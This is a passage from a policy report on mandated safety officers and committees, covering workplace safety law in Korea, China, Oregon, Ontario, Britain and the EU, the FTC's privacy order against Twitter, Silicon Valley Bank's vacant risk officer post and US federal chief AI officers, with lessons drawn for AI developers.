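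That contrast is encouraging, but tiny firms differ from larger ones in many ways. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) quotes law professor Park Kwi-cheon, who thinks that strong sanctions have reduced deaths at large companies but that sanctions alone cannot do so at small ones, which lack staff and money.

The 20% fall in workplace deaths in 2026 has several possible causes. President Lee Jae Myung's government had made preventing them a priority and stepped up enforcement. But construction, where deaths fell by 28.5%, was also in a slump, and the number of insured construction workers had fallen for 38 months in a row. The labour ministry replied, according to 세계일보's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*, that the number of building sites had increased, so the fall must be partly due to policy.

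At manufacturers with 50 or more workers, however, deaths rose from 55 to 72, mostly because of a few disasters, according to 이 (2026) in *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다*. One factory fire in Daejeon killed 14 people, and an explosion at a Hanwha Aerospace plant killed five. Falls from height, the most common cause of death, dropped by 38% across all industries. The country became better at preventing frequent accidents in a year when rare, large ones killed more people, but one year is too short to establish a pattern.

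### Inspection before an accident or punishment after it

A Chinese inspector can fine a firm for lacking a safety department before anyone is hurt, but the fine is small and the inspector may have good reasons not to impose it. South Korean prosecutors can seek a harsher penalty, a prison sentence for the chief executive, but only after a serious accident.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
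| Who needs a safety department | High-risk industries at any size, others above 100 employees; full-time staff are enough | Businesses with 500 workers and the top 200 builders, if they need three or more specialists |
| Penalty if it is missing | Up to 100,000 yuan, then suspension of production | None under the Act without a serious accident |
| Penalty for a top manager whose neglect leads to a death | At least 40% of a year's income; prosecution possible | At least a year in prison or up to 1 billion won |
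| Who enforces the rule | Mainly local inspectors | Labour ministry, prosecutors and courts |

Harsher personal penalties do not necessarily reduce accidents. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) modeled a company using game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to each other's choices. They found that making executives more responsible does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers.

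South Korea is adding other sanctions. In October 2026 Lee said that punishing people after an accident had little effect and called for strong penalties when companies fail to take precautions. An amendment published the same day will allow fines of up to 5% of operating profit from 2027, but only after at least three workers at a company have died within a year.

The Korea Times' *Labor minister urges tougher action on industrial accidents* (2026) reports that some of the inspection powers of South Korea's labour ministry will pass to local governments on 8 December. This could help inspectors reach the small firms where most deaths occur. It could also create the conflict Biddulph described in China, if mayors become reluctant to penalise local employers.

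The threat of prison led many companies to expand their safety departments before the Act took effect. It remains credible partly because workplace deaths are common. Prosecutors indicted 185 people in 2025, so Korean executives could read about a new case almost every other day. AI catastrophes would, with luck, be far too rare to give executives such regular reminders of the law, so a similar law for AI developers would need to penalise a missing or powerless safety team before an accident happens.

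## Safety committees and specialists in Europe and North America

South Korea's law puts pressure on company heads. Many rules in Europe and North America instead give workers a role, either on a safety committee with managers or as safety representatives who inspect the workplace. European Union law also requires employers to designate people to work on prevention. Researchers have often found fewer injuries where such bodies exist, but they have struggled to show that the bodies caused the difference.

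### Oregon's committees and government inspections

Oregon made safety committees mandatory in 1991. The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to employer safety committees*, a 2007 bill, quotes the law then in force, which covered every public or private employer with more than ten employees. The Oregon Revised Statutes (2015) call for equal numbers of employer representatives and employees. The employee members volunteer or are elected by their colleagues. Employers pay them their normal wage for meetings and training, and keep written records that the state can inspect. The committees set procedures for inspecting the workplace and for investigating every accident, illness and death.

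Americans had long debated whether such committees could replace unions, which were known to increase the enforcement of safety law. In 1999 the economist David Weil published a test using inspection records from the two years before and the two years after the Oregon mandate. If committees could replace unions, enforcement in non-union workplaces should have moved towards the union level.

Instead, the gap widened, because enforcement became considerably stronger in union workplaces but only slightly stronger in others. The committees therefore seem to have added to what unions were already doing. The study measured enforcement, not injuries, so it does not establish that any workplace became safer. Another change in Oregon around 1991 could have produced the same pattern if it affected union workplaces more.

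Weil (2005), in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents*, gives a reason why workers need an organisation to use their rights. Suppose better ventilation is worth $300 a year to each of 50 workers, but anyone who calls an inspector runs a risk of retaliation equivalent to losing $2,000. The call would be worth $15,000 a year to the workers as a group, but nobody makes it because the caller would bear the whole risk and receive only $300 a year of the benefit. A union can make the call on everyone's behalf. It can also make it easier for each worker to use a legal right, for instance by employing someone who knows the rules.

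A committee gives workers a place to raise the problem but does not by itself protect whoever raises it. A tester at Corvane, the hypothetical AI developer, would face a similar choice about whether to complain. A complaint that stopped a dangerous release would benefit many people, but only the tester's career would suffer.

### Injury rates in Ontario

Ontario introduced committees in two steps. From 1977, the labour ministry could order an employer to set up a joint committee of workers and managers, and workers could refuse work they believed to be dangerous. In late 1979 a second law, Bill 70, made committees compulsory in firms with more than 20 workers. Shops were exempt from important parts of the law, including the duty to form a committee.

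*The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) used the exempt shops as a comparison group. It used claims records from 436 manufacturing and 201 retail workplaces for 1976 to 1989 to count injuries and illnesses that caused lost working time.

After Bill 70, lost-time injuries in manufacturing fell by about 18%, adjusting for employment, industry, union status and a rising trend in claims. The effect grew between 1980 and 1982, which would make sense if committees needed time to learn the job. Retail had no statistically significant change.

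The new system significantly reduced lost-time injuries where managers and workers both had some sympathy for running safety jointly, but it appears to have had little effect where either side resisted. This is one of the clearest findings on why the same legal duty produces different results. However, the cooperative workplaces may have differed in other ways too, like the well-managed factories in Bangladesh.

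*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005), a systematic review, rated the quality of the Ontario study as moderate. During the study period, Ontario began charging employers for workers' compensation according to their claims, although plastics was the only industry group in the study to join the new scheme. Such charges reward employers for preventing injuries, but also for discouraging workers from claiming. Most of the sample came from a survey of workplaces that still had a certain number of employees in 1988, which left out firms that had closed by then. Bill 70 also did more than create committees, and the 18% estimate is for the whole law.

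Quebec required committees and prevention programmes from firms with more than 20 workers in its riskier industries. Robson and colleagues describe a study of 19 manufacturing sectors there between 1985 and 1988, in which productivity grew faster where more firms had adopted a prevention programme. However, the combined effect of Quebec's safety rules on productivity growth was negative, because a separate right to move to safer work was associated with much slower growth. Some parts of a safety mandate can therefore recover their costs even when others do not.

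### Britain's union safety representatives

Britain's Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 let a union that the employer recognises appoint safety representatives from the workforce. The representatives can inspect the workplace and investigate accidents and complaints, and the employer must give them paid time for this work and for training. If two representatives request a safety committee in writing, the employer must set one up.

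Workers without a recognised union had no comparable right. Regulations in 1996 required employers to consult them too, but let employers do so by talking to individuals. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, called these later efforts inadequate substitutes. By then only about 7 million of the country's 21 million workers belonged to a union.

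The most influential evidence for the British model came from a 1990 national survey, the first to record both injuries and safety arrangements at each workplace. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, sorted 432 private factories into eight groups by how they handled safety. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management decided alone. Where unions had chosen all the employee members of a safety committee, they estimated 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000, a reduction of more than half.

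Government bodies repeated this figure for years, and *The Union Effect*, published by the British union federation, the TUC, also cites the study. Officials used the study to support the 1996 rules. It had estimated that workplaces with a representative but no committee had a third fewer injuries, and the official cost-benefit analysis assumed that talking to workers individually would reduce injuries by about as much.

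The study's results were less favourable to unions than these citations suggest. Committees with no union-appointed members were associated with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, almost as large a reduction as for all-union committees. Committees with some union appointees were associated with a smaller reduction than either, 3.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Reilly and his co-authors used the good result for non-union committees to argue for extending the committee duty to workplaces without unions.

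### A famous result that did not replicate

Almost a decade later, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the British finding from the same survey. The original article did not explain every step, so they could not rebuild the sample exactly, but they came close, with 436 factories. They estimated that an all-union committee was associated with 0.6 fewer injuries per 1,000, down from 5.7 in the original study, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

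| Analysis | Survey | Injuries per 1,000, management alone | Injuries per 1,000, joint arrangements | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, all-union committees | 1990 | 10.6 | 4.9 | Unlikely |
| Nichols and colleagues, all-union committees | 1990 | 5.1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Nichols and colleagues, any joint arrangement | 1990 | 3.4 | 2.9 | Borderline |
| Nichols and colleagues, any joint arrangement | 1998 | 16.3 | 15.6 | Yes |

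The 1998 survey counted more types of injury, so its rates are not comparable with those from 1990.

Nichols and colleagues blamed the original model, which estimated the separate effects of 42 variables from only 432 factories. Some groups were tiny, such as the 13 factories with a general committee on which unions had chosen all the employee members. With so little data per variable, small differences in which factories were in the sample led to large differences in the results.

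Other researchers using the 1998 survey also disagreed with one another. One team found that general committees with union-appointed members were associated with fewer injuries, but specialised safety committees with such members were associated with more. Another found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had a say. That could mean that the committees were ineffective, that workers had demanded them in dangerous workplaces, or that the committees had encouraged people to report.

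Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, who had failed to reproduce the British result, reanalysed the 1990 data with better statistical techniques in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007). They concluded that workplaces did better where unions had a say in the safety committee and where there were representatives. This restores some support for the union model, but a result that depends on the statistical method is a weak basis for a precise claim. The figure in official documents, "over 50% fewer injuries", is not reliable. Nichols and colleagues' more modest conclusion of 2004, that employers should not leave safety to management alone, is easier to defend.

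### How careful firms can make committees look effective

Comparing workplaces with and without committees can suggest a benefit that does not exist. Suppose there are 100 factories of equal size. The 50 with careful managers have 4 injuries per 1,000 workers, and the 50 with careless managers have 10. Committees have no effect, but 40 of the careful factories have one, compared with 10 of the careless factories. Factories with committees would then average 5.2 injuries per 1,000 workers, and those without would average 8.8.

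The factories with committees would then average 5.2 injuries per 1,000, and the others 8.8. A researcher who did not know which managers were careful would report 41% fewer injuries at factories with committees, even though the committees had not prevented any. Statisticians call this selection, because the firms with committees already differed from the rest before the committees were formed.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Workers in a dangerous plant have more reason to join a union and demand a committee, so an effective committee may operate in a plant that still has more injuries than average. The British rules made this more likely, since in 1990 workers had the right to call for a committee only in workplaces with unions. Reilly and his co-authors did not test for selection.

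Nichols and colleagues checked for this problem using the 1998 survey and found it. To correct for it, they replaced the actual presence of joint arrangements with a prediction based partly on pay data. The estimated benefit then grew to 10 fewer injuries per 1,000, with 36 where management decided alone and 26 where it did not.

That result suggests that selection had been hiding a benefit, but the correction is open to doubt. It works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, but dangerous jobs may pay extra and well-run firms may pay better. Both predicted rates are also far above the survey's manufacturing average of about 16 per 1,000.

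Ontario and Oregon provide better comparisons because a law imposed committees on careful and careless employers at the same time, but each employer still chose how seriously to take the duty. Random assignment, as in the Bangladesh experiment, avoids the selection problem, but no government in Europe or North America appears to have introduced its committee rules that way.

### What union backing may add

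Case studies show why some committees have influence better than injury statistics do. Walters and colleagues visited ten British sites in the chemical and construction industries and compared their findings with earlier research. They concluded that worker representation needs a firm legal requirement, outside inspection, competent risk assessment, and capable senior managers who want it to work. They found that it also needs representatives who are independent of management, backed by a union, and in touch with the workers they represent. Most of the sites did not meet these conditions.

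*Representation and consultation on health and safety in chemicals* (Walters and Nichols, 2006) found that representation at all five sites studied fell short of what the 1977 regulations led one to expect, even though the chemical industry's high awareness of safety and established unions should have made it easier to achieve. The sites with the best-organised safety management also had the most developed representation and the better accident records, so the case studies cannot separate what the representatives achieved from what good managers would have done without them.

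Training may explain part of the union advantage. Ostry and Yassi summarise research from Quebec and Ontario which found that committees with equal numbers of union and management members were associated with lower injury rates, and worked better when members had more training and information. They also cite a review which found that having a committee does not guarantee fewer injuries, and that effective training is the critical issue. Unions often supply the training and expert advice, but a government or an employer could also provide them.

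Unions also affect what appears in the records. An earlier study of Ontario's construction industry, which the Institute for Work & Health (2021) updated, found that unionised firms were less likely to report injuries that led to lost working time and more likely to report injuries that did not. This is consistent with unions preventing serious accidents and making workers more willing to report minor ones. Unionised firms may also be better at finding light duties for injured workers, which would lead to some lost-time injuries being recorded as minor.

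In a later British study quoted in *Cooperation or resistance?*, Robinson and Smallman also linked worker participation with fewer injuries, and stressed that participation works best when unions and managers agree on how workers should have their say. Worker representatives may therefore need both independence, so that they can speak without being punished, and cooperation from managers, so that their concerns are acted on.

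The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not provide for a collective body of this kind, and the experts on China's ethics committees do not represent the staff.

### Designated specialists in the European Union

The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to consult workers and also to designate one or more of them to deal with preventing risks at work. The employer must give these workers enough time for the task and must not put them at a disadvantage for doing it. If nobody in the firm is competent, the employer must bring in an outside prevention service, but remains responsible for safety either way. Governments can let competent owners of some firms, such as very small ones, do the job themselves.

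The directive therefore requires employers to fill the post and provide some of the resources it needs, and it gives whoever holds the post some protection. It does not let the designated worker stop dangerous work on the employer's behalf, and it leaves each country to decide how many specialists a firm needs and what they must know. A bakery with eight workers and a refinery with 800 have the same basic duty, but the bakery may meet it with a few hours a month from an outside consultant.

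According to EU-OSHA's *Supporting compliance with occupational safety and health regulations*, a summary from the EU's workplace safety agency, compliance varies significantly with firm size, and micro and small businesses face barriers of their own. The agency considers legislation essential but not sufficient. Larger customers can also push their small suppliers to improve.

Norway, which is outside the EU, shows how slowly enterprises can comply with a general duty. From January 1992 every enterprise, whatever its size, had to set up a system for managing safety. Robson and colleagues reviewed surveys in which managers reported how far they had got in setting one up.

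| Year | Not started | In progress | Fully in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 66% | 25% | 8% |
| 1996 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| 1999 | 14% | 39% | 47% |

In 1993, more than half of the firms that had not started implementing the rule had never heard of it, and most of those firms were small. Progress almost stopped after 1996, and about half of firms were still not fully compliant seven years after the rule took effect. These figures come from managers describing their own firms, so actual compliance may be lower. In a study of 237 Norwegian garages, mechanics reported fewer muscle and joint problems where the manager rated the safety system as more complete, but they did not take significantly less sick leave.

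Outside specialists have expertise but little power. EU-OSHA's *Prevention services' role in supporting occupational safety and health compliance in Ireland* (2025), which draws on 22 interviews, describes three services that could not impose sanctions and relied entirely on persuasion. One of them, the State Claims Agency, had good information because the law requires Irish health and social care bodies to report incidents, and it used the data to decide where to intervene. The quality of private advisers is also a problem, and the brief recommends a public register of their training, experience and qualifications, drawing on the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London.

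*When rules become practice*, a systematic review of European research by the Swedish Agency for Work Environment Expertise, found that legislation does not lead directly to changes in workplace practice, nor do those changes lead directly to results. Countries implement EU directives differently, and a fast pace of work leaves less room for safety. Inspections that combine control with advice can change what employers do. The review also found that the safety representative's role is often unclear, so a firm may appoint one without anyone knowing what the job involves.

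### How strong the evidence is

The literature on workplace safety is large, but little of it can establish whether a mandate works. The research institute RAND Europe found 2,147 reviews of studies for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), but only 53 met its criteria. The underlying studies come from many disciplines and measure success in very different ways, so reviewers often cannot combine their results.

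The most relevant review is *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007). Safety management systems are arrangements for planning, carrying out and checking safety work, and a committee may be one part of them. The review found 13 studies of acceptable quality, only one of which was rated high. The results were mostly positive, with some null findings and no negative ones, but the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against such systems. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research centre, judged the review generally well conducted and noted that the one high-quality study, a randomised trial, had not measured injuries.

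People are more likely to publish successes than failures, so a run of positive results is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2005 version of their review, Robson and colleagues noted that all three single-workplace studies appeared to come from people who had championed the system there. None of those systems had failed, whereas research on similar quality management systems had put the failure rate at 67% to 93%. The reviewers also excluded studies of a single element, such as the British work on committees, so their conclusions about whole systems do not apply directly to a committee or a safety officer alone.

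Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) covers senior managers and boards. Across 80 studies, firms tended to have better safety records when their leaders set clear safety goals, visited worksites and monitored results. Most of the studies could not show which caused which, and much of the research came from large firms in rich countries.

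Only one of the 80 was a randomised trial. Its researchers trained owners and senior leaders of small businesses to lead on health and safety. The firms' formal policies improved, but a year later employees did not report better safety leadership or a stronger commitment to safety in their workplace. A year may have been too short for employees to notice a change.

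## Required officers at technology companies, banks and US agencies

Safety committees mostly deal with hazards that workers can see, such as an unguarded machine. Privacy officers, bank risk officers and government AI officers deal with less visible risks and often have to challenge people more senior than themselves, so their experience is probably more relevant to AI developers. In the four cases below, large organisations usually filled the required post but often did not give its holder enough time, money or independence. At Twitter, a legal order continued to influence employees after the executives responsible for it had resigned.

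### Data protection officers in the EU

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required most public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. The same duty applies to companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer advises on privacy law, monitors whether the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator.

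The GDPR gives these officers unusually strong protection. Employers must involve them in good time in every issue concerning personal data and provide the resources, access and training they need. Nobody may instruct them on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. They report directly to the highest level of management. They may have other duties only if these create no conflict of interest. This rule is broader than the one in the EU's AI code, which separates the risk officer from research and product. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

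However, the officer has no veto. Managers can go ahead with a project against the officer's advice, and the company answers for any breach.

In March 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, began an inquiry into whether officers had the position and resources the law requires (DLA Piper, 2024). Twenty-five authorities took part. They sent an agreed questionnaire to selected organisations, though some authorities modified it slightly, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

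The EDPB published the results in January 2024 and called them encouraging. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), most officers said they had the necessary skills, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently.

The inquiry nevertheless found that, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, some organisations legally required to have an officer still had none. Agence Europe says the EDPB regarded this as a major difficulty. Other organisations had appointed an officer but did not fully entrust that person with the tasks in the GDPR. Some officers lacked independence or did not report to senior management, even though the law is explicit on both points.

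Resources were a problem too, and the EDPB recommended increasing them. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB*, a trade press summary, reports that several authorities were worried about outside officers who took on too many clients. The GDPR allows organisations to hire an outside officer, which makes sense for a small firm. But a consultant who works 1,600 hours a year for 80 clients can give each an average of only 20 hours, even though all 80 firms would have filled the post.

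Some employers also gave their officers unrelated work, which sometimes led to a conflict of interest. For example, if a hospital's data protection officer also chooses the software that stores patient records, the officer has to judge their own choice and will find it awkward to report that the software is unsafe.

The favourable results are self-reported, and some officers may have been reluctant to tell a regulator that they lacked skill or independence. The inquiry also examined the officers' position and did not measure whether personal data were safer where officers had more time or authority. It is therefore stronger evidence that an implementation gap remains despite detailed legal protection than that the officers reduce harm.

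### The privacy order against Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can impose requirements on a single company in a settlement. In 2011 it accused Twitter of misleading users about how well it protected their information. Twitter accepted an order to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it regularly.

In 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken that order. Between 2013 and 2019 the company had collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure people's accounts, but had also used them to target advertising. Twitter paid $150 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to a stricter order that runs until 2042.

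The new order requires a combined privacy and security programme. FTC commissioners Wilson and Phillips (2022) noted that the agency had first imposed this dual obligation on Facebook in 2019. The company must assess the risks of every new or modified product and add safeguards before launch. It must also control access to user data. An independent assessor examines the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say. If the FTC demands further information, the company must provide it within 14 days under penalty of perjury.

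The order also restricts who may decide how the company collects and uses people's information. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which Twitter's successor asks the FTC to end the order, describes these decision-makers as a small group of designated officers. Few of the AI rules are this specific about who makes a decision.

### The executives leave

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and the first layoffs, on 4 November, cut about half of its workforce. Within days the chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned. They left the day before the company's compliance report to the FTC was due, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022).

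The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed, drawing on testimony from five former employees. The three executives had been the last remaining members of the committee that adapted Twitter's data policies to the order. Nearly half of the security governance, risk and compliance team had also left.

These departures left nobody responsible for many of the company's controls, which are specific safeguards such as limits on who can open a database. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that about 37% of the privacy controls had no owner. Lea Kissner, who had led information security, put the share for security controls at about half. The programme still formally existed, but a safeguard that nobody operates can stop working without anyone noticing.

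Musk took over supervision of Twitter's privacy programme himself. When a security manager, Seth Wilson, asked where to report incidents now that the responsible executives had left, Musk replied that he was "the single person responsible" and that Wilson should come straight to him. This made clear who was accountable, and no one at the company had more authority. But Musk was also the chief executive and the only director, so the arrangement was weaker even than Corvane's after its head of research took over risk monitoring.

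### How the remaining staff acted

In early December 2022 Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter". Employees gave the journalist a company laptop and an internal account, and the plan was to add privileges beyond an ordinary employee's. Longtime security staff feared that this would expose private user information and might violate the FTC's order, so they intervened. Instead, employees looked things up in the systems for the journalist.

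Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in a letter to Congress that Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order, and she credited the order with making sure that employees protected users' information (FTC, 2024). The agency then stopped asking about the matter.

This was a success for a mandated programme, even though its leaders had already left. The staff had no formal veto, but they knew what the order prohibited and controlled the technical steps needed to carry out Musk's instruction. They also offered the journalist another way to do the work, which was probably easier for Musk to accept than a refusal. The order's contribution is less certain, since experienced security staff might have objected to unrestricted access without it.

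The same employees had less success when Musk was in a hurry:

- Musk wanted to launch Twitter Blue, a paid verification service, immediately. Kieran testified that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's normal process. Managers ignored some of the security team's recommendations, including ways to stop people from buying verification to impersonate others. Twitter suspended the service a day after launch because of fake accounts.
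- In December Musk ordered staff to move servers between data centres in days or weeks. Company policy was to wipe servers before they left a building, but Wilson testified that there was too little time to design a process that complied. The servers moved unwiped.
- Wilson also saw a text message from Musk saying that an executive assistant should get access to certain systems at once, and that anybody standing in the way should lose their job.

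The rushed Twitter Blue review may not have broken the new order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) gives 22 November 2022 as the deadline for putting the programme in place, and Twitter Blue launched earlier that month. The case still shows how a review can lose its value if the launch date is fixed first.

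The Justice Department's filing is one side's argument, and it relies heavily on people who had left the company. X Corp. argues that the FTC was hostile to its new owner. The agency sent three demand letters in the five months before Musk's purchase, and 17 letters with more than 200 demands afterwards. The government replies that mass layoffs among the staff who protected user data were a good reason to ask questions.

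### The outside assessor

Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) in July 2022 to do the first assessment under the order. EY planned to start work on site in January 2023, but in December Twitter said it lacked the staff to help. EY's main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. In February Twitter proposed starting on 15 March, which EY feared would leave too little time before the July deadline. EY resigned on 27 February.

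An assessor needs people inside the company to supply records, explain the controls and sign for their accuracy. David Roque, the EY partner in charge, testified that EY had begun to wonder whether anyone at the company would be able to sign, and that the whole internal audit team had left. Cutting the internal teams had thus disabled the external assessment as well. Illinois's audits of AI developers will depend on the same kind of cooperation.

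Roque also testified that FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out and said they would be surprised if it found no problems in certain areas. Roque felt the agency was trying to influence the outcome before the work had begun. The FTC had good reason to expect problems, since the company's own information showed that controls lacked owners. But a company can more easily dismiss a critical assessment if the regulator seems to have decided the result in advance.

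The order stayed in force through all this. X Corp. asked a federal court in 2023 to end or modify it, but failed. The FTC approved another firm, FTI Consulting, which has since completed two assessments. According to X Corp., FTI's latest report found no material breach of the order between May 2023 and May 2025. The company is quoting selectively from a report that the public cannot read in full, but FTI's conclusion suggests that X Corp. did rebuild its programme. Recurring outside assessments seem to have given the company a reason to do so, even after nearly everyone who had negotiated the order had left.

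### The order and xAI

In March 2025 Musk merged X with xAI, his AI company, so the order now binds a business in the same corporate group as a frontier developer. The order protects user data and does not cover dangerous capabilities. It still sets stricter requirements for internal responsibility than xAI's own safety framework, which had no dedicated risk officer when SaferAI scored it.

X Corp. now cites its connection with xAI as a reason to end the order. In its May 2026 petition, the company argues that the order diverts engineers from innovation to paperwork and holds back American leadership in AI. It says the order has cost it nearly $17 million so far, or roughly $4 million a year. The total is about a ninth of the 2022 penalty. X Corp. also argues that the company that broke its promises no longer exists and that other privacy laws already require most of the same safeguards.

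The FTC may be receptive to the petition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). In June 2026, the FTC asked for public comments on the petition. In July, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and 14 other organisations urged it to keep the order intact, arguing that X's current leadership was a serious risk to privacy. The FTC does not appear to have ruled yet.

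An order meant to last 20 years can depend on who runs the regulator four years later. The same could be true of any AI safety requirement that an agency can waive.

### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

American bank regulators require a named officer for risk, which most of the AI laws do not. Under Federal Reserve rules, a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The officer oversees company-wide risk limits and reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The company must set the officer's pay so it does not discourage an objective view of risk. The rules set no deadline for replacing an officer who leaves.

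Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had roughly $200 billion in assets in 2022. Early that year it began talks with its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about her leaving the job. She stepped down on 29 April and moved to a non-executive role that included helping to find a successor, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reports that she left the company in October and that Kim Olson took over in December. The post was vacant for about eight months, although the bank had started the process and had time to prepare.

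The vacancy overlapped with a rapid rise in interest rates in 2022. SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities while rates were low, and such securities lose value when rates rise. Suppose a bank spends $100 of deposits on a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year. If new bonds start paying 4%, a buyer will give only about $80 for the old one. The bank can avoid the loss by keeping the bond for ten years, but not if depositors want their money back sooner. SVB's depositors did in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

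A chief risk officer's job includes warning about this danger, but official reviewers blamed SVB's failure on much broader problems than the empty post. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It found that senior leaders had failed to manage basic interest rate and withdrawal risks, and that directors had failed to hold them accountable. It also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. None of the review's four main conclusions mentions the vacancy.

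The vacancy is also an incomplete explanation because SVB bought many of the securities while Izurieta was still its risk officer. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that management had emphasised growth and failed to introduce the controls that such growth required. A new officer in May 2022 would have inherited the problem and could have pressed the bank to limit further losses or raise money earlier, but the executives who had ignored the risk for years might have ignored this advice too. The vacancy probably made the problem worse, and it was also a sign of how little importance SVB gave to managing risk.

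On 31 May 2022, a month after Izurieta stepped down, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator wrote to SVB's directors about an assessment of the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management. But Michael Barr, who led the later review, acknowledged that supervisors "did not force SVB to fix its problems, even as those problems worsened", in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. According to Semafor, the review also blamed a 2019 relaxation of the rules for regional banks.

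Investors got the details of SVB's change of risk officer even later, in a proxy statement (a document for shareholders before their annual meeting) that the bank filed on 3 March 2023, one week before it failed. An annual disclosure can be accurate and still arrive too late to be useful. China's work safety law handles this better by requiring mines and some other high-risk firms to notify the regulator when they appoint or remove a safety manager.

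### Chief AI officers in US agencies

In October 2023 President Joe Biden also ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget made these officers responsible for coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. The same person is therefore supposed to both encourage and restrain the use of AI, a combination that many of the rules for companies try to avoid.

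Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reviewed what 266 agencies had made public by 20 October 2024. Only 80 (30%) had named a chief AI officer on an official website. The share was 94% (33 of 35) among the largest and most prominent agencies and about 20% (47 of 231) among the rest.

The difference probably exists partly because large agencies have more senior staff to choose from and the White House watches them more closely. Small agencies may use little AI and see less need for an officer. Some may also have appointed one without announcing it, and the researchers could count only public appointments.

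Of the officers agencies had named, 89% already had another main role, such as chief information officer, and received the AI title in addition. Only one agency appointed someone from outside government. Just over half of the officers had identifiable technology experience outside government, but only a minority of those seemed to have worked mainly on AI.

Giving a chief information officer a second title can be reasonable, because that person already has a budget, staff and a seat at senior meetings, which a newcomer would have to negotiate for. But, like the hospital's data protection officer, they may have to evaluate their own decisions.

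About 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding for 2025, possibly because the budget was uncertain. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's operations, enough for perhaps one or two senior employees. The Defense Department was an exception, requesting $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

Agencies also had to publish plans for complying with the new rules. Of the large agencies, 86% published a plan or a statement about their AI use, whereas only 12% of the agencies covered by an earlier order had published the plans it required. Closer attention from the White House seems to have helped. The 42 full plans were much stronger on structure than on safeguards.

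| Content of the plan | Agencies | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use, such as a lack of money or expertise | 28 | 67% |
| Work on internal guidance for generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| Details of how those safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

Four times as many agencies announced a committee as gave details of their safeguards. Announcing a committee is easier than explaining how staff will stop a chatbot from leaking private records. These figures measure only what agencies wrote, and some agencies may have had good safeguards that they did not describe.

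In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced Biden's guidance but kept the requirement that agencies name officers, and gave them until early June to do so. It also took down the public list of officers on AI.gov, so FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, compiled its own.

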